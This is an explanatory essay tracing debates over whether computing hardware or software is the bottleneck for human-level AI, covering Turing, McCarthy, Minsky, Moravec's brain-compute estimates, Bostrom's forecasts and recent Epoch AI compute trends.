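# Is Computing Hardware Sufficient for Human-Level AI? How Expert Opinion Turned from Hardware to Software

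## What it means to say that hardware is sufficient

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do virtually all the cognitive work a person can do. It needs hardware, the machines that calculate, and software, the algorithms, programs and training methods that turn calculation into intelligent behaviour. Researchers have disagreed since the first electronic computers about which of the two was holding the field back. The hardware-sufficiency claim is that existing computers, or ones expected soon, could produce human-level AI if anyone knew the right software to run on them. The opposing view is that the machines are too weak, and that the value of good ideas will not become clear until the machines improve.

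Anyone who forecasts AI has to decide, at least roughly, whether the missing part is hardware or research ideas. If it is hardware, a forecaster can estimate how much calculation the brain does, then extend the decades-long fall in the price of computing to predict when that much will be affordable. The price trend can't give a date if the missing part is research ideas. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes this way of forecasting from hardware in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, and names the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as its classic users. He also gives the basic objection that somebody has to create the software too, which might be very hard. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and had replies.

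In *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), the research group AI Impacts reasons that if hardware progress matters much more than software progress, human-level AI should arrive roughly when computers match the brain's speed at the brain's cost. But human-level AI could run on a weaker machine if its software used hardware more efficiently than the brain does, and would need a stronger one if its software were less efficient. So any claim that a computer is "enough" rests on an assumption about how good the software will be, which people often leave unstated.

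### Operations, memory and Moore's law

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation (an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) on two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. Older estimates often use MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. An instruction can be an addition, but it can also be a step like copying a number or jumping to another line of the program, so MIPS can't be converted to FLOPS at a fixed rate. "Compute" means the amount of calculation a machine can do or a task uses.

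Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory to hold the data and enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Without them the fast circuits sit idle, and Carlsmith notes that FLOPS are often not the bottleneck in brain modelling and AI. One of his examples is the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections between nerve cells, so his program had to rebuild the simulated anatomy at every time step.

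The same problem affects AI chips, so estimates of how much hardware exists depend on the measure used. Nvidia's H100 and H800 have the same peak speed, but the H800 has worse bandwidth. Denain and Wu (2026) therefore assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the H800 spends less of its time on useful arithmetic. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips on FLOPS, memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while plain compute grew 2.6-fold.

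Most arguments about future hardware start from Moore's law. In *Electronics* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum, his trend line went through five data points. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade (quoted in WikiChip).

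Moore's law described the number of components on a chip, but people often use the name loosely for the trend that AI forecasts depend on, the amount of calculation a dollar buys. The two trends are related, but growth in calculation per dollar is less steady than the name suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. There was hardly any growth until mid-2024, then a jump as a new generation of chips took over. These figures are based on peak performance from specification sheets, and real performance can differ a lot.

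How much hardware a project uses depends on its budget as well as the price of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute came from developers spending more, which a forecast based on chip prices alone would have missed.

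### Sufficient for what, and at what price

An AI system's running compute is the calculation needed to operate it once it is finished. Modern systems get their abilities by learning from data, and the calculation this takes, the training compute, is usually far larger. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network, ResNet-152, that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. He counts a trained model as software, and points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. On that view, a shortage of software can result from a shortage of the hardware needed for training.

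Before the final training run, developers have to do research to find out what to train and how. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs of models it released. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could differ because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. A computer big enough to train a system may therefore be too small for a laboratory that still has to work out the method. It is hard to say how much more computing the laboratory would need. A company that already knows what works should be able to skip many of the experiments, but Denain and Wu find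 only weak evidence on how much this saves.

Whether hardware is sufficient can also depend on its price. A single supercomputer that ran one human-level program would show that human-level AI is possible, but it might cost far more than the person it matched. AI Impacts uses a stricter standard, calling hardware human-level only if it performs as many computations as a brain at no greater cost. The group assumes that a person earns very roughly $100 an hour and that hardware lasts about three years, so hardware running around the clock could cost up to about $2.6 million and still meet the standard. The Fugaku supercomputer, which Carlsmith lists at about 4×10¹⁷ FLOPS and $1 billion, would cost far more than that limit if the program needed the whole machine.

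People also disagree about what the machine has to do. A functional estimate gives the computing needed to do what the brain does, by any method. An emulation estimate gives the computing needed to simulate the brain's parts and their interactions. An example from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) illustrates the difference. He considered a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly unpredictable answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. The computer would match the analyser's function without simulating its mechanism. A functional estimate can therefore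 be much lower than an emulation estimate, though nobody can be sure how much lower until the program exists.

A single H100 chip shows how far these tests diverge. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOPS could match the brain at its tasks with the right software. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOPS, so if he is right, one chip has almost exactly the speed to run a human-level system, though whether it has enough memory is a separate question. The H100 also passes on price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by March 2026 one rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract, about a fortieth of AI Impacts' $100.

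Now give the same chip the job of training. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At peak speed one H100 would need

5×10²⁶ ÷ 9.89×10¹⁴ ≈ 5×10¹¹ seconds,

or about 16,000 years, and real training runs reach only a fraction of peak speed. If the research before the run cost ten times as much as the run itself, as at OpenAI in 2024, the chip falls short by another factor of about ten. Somebody who calls hardware sufficient because of the first calculation and somebody who calls it insufficient because of the second can agree on every number.

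### Turing and the Dartmouth proposal

The hardware-sufficiency claim is as old as the field. In 1950, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking both typed questions. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of guessing right after five minutes, which is a much lower standard than human-level AI.

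Turing's case about hardware began with the fact that any digital computer can imitate any other, given enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program. He reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, favored the lower values, and guessed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction. He said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ digits, about 125 megabytes, and he thought a store of 10⁷ digits was feasible with the techniques of the day. The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000. He thought the machines were probably already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. That left the program, so Turing wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming".

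The argument about speed is the weak point because it compares one component with one cell. A brain has tens of billions of cells working at once, and a thousandfold speed advantage makes up for little of that difference. Later estimates that multiply by the number of cells or connections are far higher. Turing also gave no derivation for his storage figure, and he told his readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. By 2000, ordinary home computers had 10⁹ binary digits of storage, but no program could play the game as well as he had forecast.

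Turing estimated how much work the programming would take. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, writing roughly 10⁹ digits, the same as his storage figure. He wanted a faster method, and proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He assumed the education would take about as much work as a human child's, but did not estimate how much computing it would use. His claim is therefore about running compute. It is a functional claim and sets no limit on price. It concerns machines he expected soon rather than existing ones, since the storage he wanted was a hundred times what he called practicable.

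A year later, in *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May, Turing was more cautious about the harder task of imitating the brain itself by calculating what it would do, which is closer to emulation. He said that existing computers might well be fast enough but probably lacked the storage, and that the job would probably need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. He compared the situation to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to put on it. He regarded the lack of paper as a technical or financial problem and the lack of knowledge as more fundamental.

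The founders of AI as a named field held a similar view. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (August 1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conceded that the speed and memory of existing computers "may be insufficient" to simulate many of the higher functions of the brain. But they wrote that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines they had. Rochester's involvement gives this judgment some credibility, since he had helped design the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide use.

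McCarthy and colleagues claimed only that software was the bigger obstacle in 1955, not that the hardware was sufficient. Their claim could be true even if the hardware was also far too weak. They did not estimate how much computing the brain does, so nobody could check how far short the hardware might fall. They did see that the amount of computing needed depends on the method. In another item on their list, they noted that one can solve any well-defined problem by trying every possible answer in turn, that this is inefficient, and that the field lacked a theory of how large a calculation has to be.

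### Whose opinions count

McCarthy and Minsky kept defending versions of this view for decades, and people with different kinds of knowledge later joined the argument. AI researchers know what programs can do on the machines they have. Roboticists, especially Moravec, approached the question by asking how much computing vision and movement require. Neuroscientists know how much about the brain is still unexplained, which matters most for emulation. Philosophers have examined the assumptions behind comparing brains to computers, and forecasters have tried to use all of this to estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

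Some of these groups' opinions are better recorded than others'. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that about 70 percent of the individual predictions in one collection came from the earliest AI scientists, from a tight-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People in such a collection may agree only because they had read each other's work. The more than 30 experts Carlsmith consulted, many of them neuroscientists, were not a representative sample either. He suspects that the way he found them favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates of the computing required, and he reports no consensus on the number in neuroscience or anywhere else.

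## McCarthy and Minsky against Moravec: were existing computers already fast enough?

In the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and his co-authors said only that programming was a bigger obstacle than hardware. McCarthy went further in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers. He thought "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them. Thirty years earlier, most AI laboratories used the PDP-10, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer that ran at just under 1 MIPS, and the largest scientific computers were about a hundred times faster. McCarthy's claim covers the computing needed to run the program, but he did not say how much it would take to discover it.

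### McCarthy's and Minsky's reasons

McCarthy argued that if people beat computers at some task, or computers need a great deal of calculation to do as well as people, the programmers don't understand the mental mechanisms that the task requires. His main example was chess. By 2007 chess programs played at grandmaster level, but in his view they were substituting computation for understanding, and better understanding would allow programs to play at human strength with far less computation. The substitution failed in the board game Go. A person divides a Go position into parts, analyses each one, then considers how they interact. Programs lacked this mechanism and played very badly, which McCarthy called a "scandalous weakness".

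This reasoning assumes that human thinking takes little computation. If a chess master's brain unconsciously does trillions of operations, a program that also needs trillions isn't evidence of ignorance. So McCarthy's argument depends on how much the brain computes, and he gave no estimate.

Minsky made a more extreme claim in May 1998, on a visit to São Paulo. Sabbatini's *Interview with Marvin Minsky* reports him saying that hardware was not the limiting factor, and that even a 1 MHz machine was probably faster than a brain and lacked only the right software. A 1 MHz clock ticks a million times a second, so a simple processor with one runs at 1 MIPS or less. Minsky also thought that the common-sense knowledge such a program needed would fit on one 650-megabyte CD-ROM, but that research was lacking on how to represent and use it. He knew of no more than five people working on this, and when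 Sabbatini asked how soon computers would have common sense, he answered "Never, at the present rate."

Sabbatini put the interview together from questions asked in several settings, and Minsky may have made the 1 MHz remark off the cuff. The storage claim had a calculation behind it, which Minsky (1994) gives in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took memory tests. In none of them did people retain more than about 2 bits per second for any extended period. Somebody who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would learn

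2 bits × 43,200 seconds × 365 days × 100 years ≈ 3×10⁹ bits,

or about 400 megabytes.

The total may leave out much of what people know but cannot recite. Minsky admitted that nobody had a well-founded estimate for skills like painting or skiing, though he saw no reason to think they needed more. The figure also omits whatever the brain's inherited wiring contributes, and it does not measure speed. On speed, Minsky relied on the fact that events in computer chips happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells. Like Turing, he was comparing one component with one cell, and his comparison has the same flaw. Minsky put the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at about a hundred trillion. If they all do useful work at once, a millionfold advantage in speed still leaves the computer a hundred million times slower than the brain.

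### How orthodox the view was

Hans Moravec, McCarthy's doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, became the best-known opponent of this view. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that it was the orthodoxy in AI at the time. He says McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes a 1978 version that calls for 1.7 Einsteins, several Maxwells and Faradays, and three tenths of the Manhattan Project's funding.

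The main evidence for the orthodoxy therefore comes from Moravec, who was arguing against it. His account from the time is also more complicated. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) wrote that many people in the early days of AI suspected their machines were much too small, but hoped that mathematics and better computers would soon make up the difference. When results stayed poor, he wrote, the field stopped discussing the problem. He blamed wishful thinking, fear of losing funds if AI looked impractical, and a kind of snobbery among leading researchers, who wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the work lies in finding laws. The Dartmouth proposal's concession about hardware fits this history.

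McCarthy wrote in 2007 that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, but he described the claim that old computers were fast enough as "my own opinion" and noted that some people disagreed. The majority may not have shared his view of hardware, because a researcher can believe that AI needs both new ideas and faster machines. The evidence suggests that his view was influential in the leading laboratories, above all among people who worked on abstract reasoning, but nobody seems to have counted how many held it.

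### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was programming a PDP-10 to judge distance from pairs of images, and he found the machine far too slow to do even that basic task at the speed a robot would need. In his 1976 essay, he estimated in two ways that the shortfall was a factor of about a million.

Moravec first compared the PDP-10 with the human visual system. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as having a million points. He judged the visual cortex to be about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that applies one simple operation to an image, and the eye handles about ten images a second. By this reasoning, human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations per second, each to a whole million-point image. A carefully written PDP-10 program took at least 160 seconds to apply one,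 so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then reduced this figure by a factor of about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and estimated that vision alone would require 100,000 PDP-10s.

The other calculation measured how unpredictably a system can change state, in bits per second. Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second, which gives 4×10¹³ bits per second. He put the PDP-10 at no more than about 10⁷. This estimate is much weaker than the first because a system can change state unpredictably without computing anything useful. He also had to assume that neurons are simple switches and that the brain uses them efficiently.

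He compared AI research to early aviation. Flight is extremely difficult without enough power for the weight, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings once they have some bad aeroplanes to study. Faster machines would let researchers try competing schemes that were impractical in 1976, and the results would suggest better ones. His argument is as much about research compute, the calculation needed to find out what works, as about running a finished program.

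McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a file dated 29 May 1976 that carries his initials. He doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for. He thought that existing computers, programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He also rejected Moravec's statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. By Moravec's own numbers, one picture would take a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could have run it slowly and shown that it worked.

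I think the best argument on McCarthy's side is that a slow computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so if only speed is missing, a patient researcher should be able to demonstrate the result. Moravec would have to answer that nobody can develop a program while waiting two days for each trial, which is also plausible. He later cited programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, so researchers did eventually produce some slow demonstrations.

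In the same note, McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase that Moravec proposed. McCarthy was defending a claim about what was possible on existing machines, while Moravec was mostly making a claim about the quickest way to reach AI, so both could be right.

Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) comes close to saying so. He allowed that a highly abstract program for humanlike intelligence might run on existing computers, but thought that finding it could take lifetimes of work by geniuses, or be beyond people. A program that imitates the brain in more detail needs more computing and less ingenuity. He found the claim that existing computers were fast enough plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. If a 1-MIPS computer receives ten images a second, each with a million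 points, it has one instruction for every ten points, which is too few even to look at them all. This seems to me decisive against the 1 MHz claim for sight at human speed.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand its function fairly well, and robot vision programs do something similar, so he could use it to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. Moravec (1998) sets out the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina reports edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second. An efficient program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That gives

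1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so if all nerve tissue computes about as densely,

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS,

or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. It is a functional estimate. It works out at only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec said was probably too few to simulate one. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of neurons achieve together.

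Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Multiplying the two gives about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which would make him and Deep Blue about equally powerful at the game.

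The check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. McCarthy concluded from the same machine that its designers lacked an important idea and were using extra computation to make up for it. The match is consistent with both readings. It does show that a program without humanlike understanding could reach the top at one task with enough computing, which is some support for Moravec's view of how progress happens.

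The journal that published the 1998 paper also printed objections, along with Moravec's replies. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neural modeller Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical, because it is flat and highly optimized for one job, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with good computational analogues. He thought his figure could be too high, if evolution had packed the retina with unusually dense circuitry because sight matters so much, or too low, if the need to keep the retina thin and transparent had limited its circuitry.

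Sandberg also preferred to scale up by the number of neurons. The retina has about 10⁸ and he gave the brain 10¹¹ to 10¹², a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is 10 to 100 times less than Moravec's estimate. Moravec defended scaling by volume on the ground that neurons differ greatly in size and evolution should get the most computation out of each unit of tissue, however many cells it contains. This argument is reasonable, but nobody had tested it, and the choice of ratio changes the estimate by up to a hundredfold.

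Sandberg separately estimated 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure, from signals passing between small columns of cells in the cortex. Moravec objected to counting signals at all, because systems built differently can use many or few switching events to get the same result. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, thought that microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons, might also compute and raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec had a better answer to this objection, which was that he had measured what a whole piece of tissue accomplishes, so his total already included the contribution of anything inside its cells.

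These objections leave a range of about 10¹² to 10¹⁶ operations per second. Even the low end is a million times the speed of a 1-MIPS computer, but this doesn't refute McCarthy, who thought a program could use far fewer operations than the brain.

### Did AI improve when the machines did?

Moravec also had a historical argument. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributes this to shrinking budgets. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade, so the falling price of computing power only offset the smaller budgets. After 1990, budgets per machine had little further to fall, and the power available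 to each program roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

According to Moravec, programs then began to read printed text, transcribe continuous speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years. He thought each tenfold increase in computing power gave robot vision a new ability: 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Text readers on 10-MIPS machines relied on hand-designed features, but at 100 MIPS programs could learn typefaces from examples.

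The economist Robin Hanson pointed out a problem with Moravec's choice of cases. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting were fields many AI researchers had avoided because they expected raw speed to limit progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and Moravec had given no reason to expect faster computers to help with them. Hanson also asked whether Moravec's argument implied firing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

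Moravec replied that most of human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge, so the researchers who worked only on conscious reasoning had made a giant mistake. He answered the proposal about firing people with a toy model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get enough computing for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the whole budget get it in year 14. But he didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. In his model, hardware sets the earliest date, and people still have to finish a great deal of work by that date. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, but insisted that under the conditions of 1998 computing power was "the pacing factor".

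He also attributed AI's slow machines mainly to lack of money, but partly to McCarthy and others, who had taught generations of students that they didn't need anything faster. If he was right, the belief that existing computers were fast enough helped prevent the experiments that might have tested it.

### The dates Moravec attached to his estimates

Moravec revised his estimate of the brain's computing upward twice. The figures for 1974 and the 1980s below come from his recollections in 2004.

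| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Basis | Date and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | About ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s, about 10¹² | Vision and changes of state | About 1986, for $1 million |
| End of the 1970s | No new figure | No new calculation | About 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
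| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | The 2020s, for about $1,000 |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by weight | 30 or 40 years, in a personal computer |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by weight | 20 or 30 years, in a personal computer |

Moravec's predicted dates slipped by about half a century, partly because his later forecast required much cheaper hardware. In 1974 he imagined a national project on the scale of the Apollo programme. By 1998 he was asking when enough computing power to match a brain would cost as little as a home computer, because he thought nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person.

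Moravec's 1976 forecast was too optimistic even about hardware. He assumed that prices would fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did just over 10 trillion operations a second, for a record low price of about $6 million. That is about 1.7 trillion operations per second for each million dollars, so his target for 1986 was met nearly twenty years late.

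Moravec lengthened his forecast within about a year of the 1998 paper, then hardly changed it over the next decade. His original *Rise of the Robots* (1999) and the updated version, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), both predict robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. The remaining wait fell from 30 or 40 years in the first version to 20 or 30 in the second. People sometimes date the longer forecast to a 2009 article, as Grace (2015) did in a post for AI Impacts, but that article is a reprint of the 2008 version.

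The 2008 update does make a less obvious revision, raising Moravec's estimates of the computing power robots need. In 1999 he put a guppy's brain at 1,000 MIPS and thought that would be enough to guide mobile robots reliably through unfamiliar places. In 2008 he put it at 10,000 MIPS. He also raised his estimate for the first "universal robots", which would have the mind of a lizard and do almost any simple chore, from 5,000 MIPS to 20,000, but still expected them in 2010. The new guppy figure fits his own scaling better, since a brain of a tenth of a gram should need about 6,700 MIPS. Still, he raised his estimates after computers had reached the earlier ones and the robots he predicted had not appeared.

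By 2008 some desktop machines had reached 50,000 MIPS, more than double what the lizard needed, but no robot with the promised range of household skills appeared by 2010. That counts against the idea that computing power alone determined the rate of progress in robotics, Moravec's own field. His hardware forecast did much better. A single H100 chip performs about ten times 10¹⁴ operations per second, if one FLOP counts as one instruction.

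### A language model on a CD-ROM

Present software allows a rough test of what McCarthy and Minsky claimed. A language model is a program that has learned from text to predict the next word fragment, and it stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. A small one has a billion parameters. At 4 bits each they take up

10⁹ × 4 bits = 4×10⁹ bits = 500 megabytes,

which fits on Minsky's CD-ROM with room to spare. To produce one word fragment the model does about two operations per parameter, or 2×10⁹ in all. A 1-MIPS computer, if it managed one operation per instruction, would need 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. An answer of a hundred fragments would take more than two days.

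A PDP-10 also had only a little over a megabyte of memory, so it would have to read the whole model from disk for every fragment. At the 6.4 million bits per second that Moravec gives for its disk channel, this would add about ten minutes, unless the machine could read and calculate at the same time. A person speaks roughly three fragments a second, so the computer would have to be at least 6,000 times faster to keep up.

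Minsky was right that a surprising amount of language and general knowledge fits in a few hundred megabytes. In 1998 he complained that no robot could understand a first-grade child's story, and a model of this size can usually answer simple questions about one. But it is nowhere near able to do virtually all the cognitive work a person can. The test also counts against Minsky's view on speed, because this kind of program needs thousands of times more than 1 MIPS. That is still far less than Moravec's estimate for the brain, which is a hundred million times more than 1 MIPS.

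McCarthy could reply that this is a wasteful way to produce language. The model uses all its parameters for every fragment of text, and he would probably have seen that as another case of using computation in place of understanding. A program that nobody has written might need a thousandth of the computation, and neither the arithmetic nor decades of failure to find such a program can rule it out. Moravec's position is easier to test. He said in 1999 that if he was wrong, people would someday find human or animal skills that robots still lacked when their computers could match the computing power of the whole brain.

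Training such a model takes far more computing than running it. Each fragment of training text requires about six operations per parameter, so training a billion parameters on a trillion fragments, a modest amount by present standards, takes 6×10²¹ operations. A 1-MIPS computer would need about 190 million years to do this.

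## Kurzweil, Bostrom and Lanier: does faster hardware bring the software with it?

Around 2000 the debate shifted from whether existing computers were fast enough to whether anyone would know what to run on faster ones. Most participants now expected computers to match the brain's speed within a few decades. The optimists thought brain research would supply the software at about the same time as the hardware, or soon after. Their critics saw no sign that software was improving nearly as fast as chips.

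### Bostrom's forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case for expecting superintelligence by 2033. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He thought it would follow soon after human-level AI, so most of the paper is about when human-level AI could arrive.

He started with the hardware. His high estimate of the brain's processing power counts the signals that pass between nerve cells:

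10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5×10¹⁷ bits per second,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ and treated as operations per second. He thought the true figure could be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. For his low estimate he used Moravec's 10¹⁴, scaled up from the retina.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5×10¹² operations per second, so 10¹⁴ was about six doublings away and 10¹⁷ about sixteen. Bostrom assumed a doubling every 12 to 18 months, which put 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. These dates are for the fastest supercomputer in the world, whatever it cost, and he allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as fast. The later dates also depend on Moore's law, which he doubted had much predictive power beyond about 2012.

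The low estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second assumes that a program can replace each block of about 1,000 neurons with a shortcut that does the same job, and nobody knew how to write such shortcuts for the cortex. Bostrom admitted that researchers might not find these shortcuts until they had already built a whole artificial brain without them. If so, the first human-level AI would need something closer to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and only its successors could run on less. Much of the thousandfold gap between his two estimates therefore reflects uncertainty about software.

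He did not expect programmers to write that software by hand, and he had little hope for projects like CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules into a knowledge base. He proposed copying the way brains learn, which would take the right learning rules, a suitable starting structure for the network, and a rich stream of experience. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs could already provide the experience. He guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps two or three.

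The starting structure was the harder problem, because the plan would be hopeless if human intelligence depended on a huge amount of inherited wiring. Bostrom cited evidence that it doesn't. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, the region came to respond to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. The cortex also looks much the same from one region to another, and the human line pulled ahead of other apes too recently for evolution to have added much detailed wiring. This is decent evidence that the cortex is a general-purpose learner, but it doesn't show what the learning rules are. Bostrom estimated that we would know enough about them by 2012, a date he called "a wild guess".

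Bostrom also underestimated an existing method, backpropagation, which trains an artificial neural network by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. He thought it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, which was one reason to look to the brain for something better. Developers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections, so part of the software he expected from neuroscience already existed.

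### What Bostrom changed in ten years

Bostrom added four dated postscripts to the paper, which make it possible to follow the forecast as the first deadlines passed.

| Postscript | Hardware | Software and overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | IBM is to deliver a machine with 10¹³ operations per second in 2000, on trend or slightly ahead | No news |
| August 2000 | Somewhat faster than expected; IBM plans a machine with over 10¹⁵ for about 2005 | Progress is harder to quantify |
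| October 2005 | IBM's Blue Gene/L has reached 2.6×10¹⁴, more than Moravec's estimate for the brain | No dramatic breakthrough in general AI |
| March 2008 | No news | No major breakthrough; less than a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2033 |

The hardware forecast was good. From 1997 to 2005 the record speed doubled about every thirteen months, close to the faster of his two assumptions. It passed both 10¹⁴ and his high estimate in time. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, puts the fastest supercomputer of December 2021, Fugaku, at 4.88×10¹⁷.

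The software side is harder to judge. In 1998 Bostrom argued that the failures of AI in the 1970s and 1980s were no evidence against its future, because the hardware of the time, at around a million operations per second, could not have supported it. By 2005 a computer had met his low estimate of the hardware needed, but he saw no breakthrough. AI researchers may still have been unable to get time on such machines, as he had warned, or the real requirement may have been closer to 10¹⁷ operations per second, or the programs may have been missing. We can't tell from his postscripts which explanation is right, and he doesn't return to the guess of 2012 in any of them.

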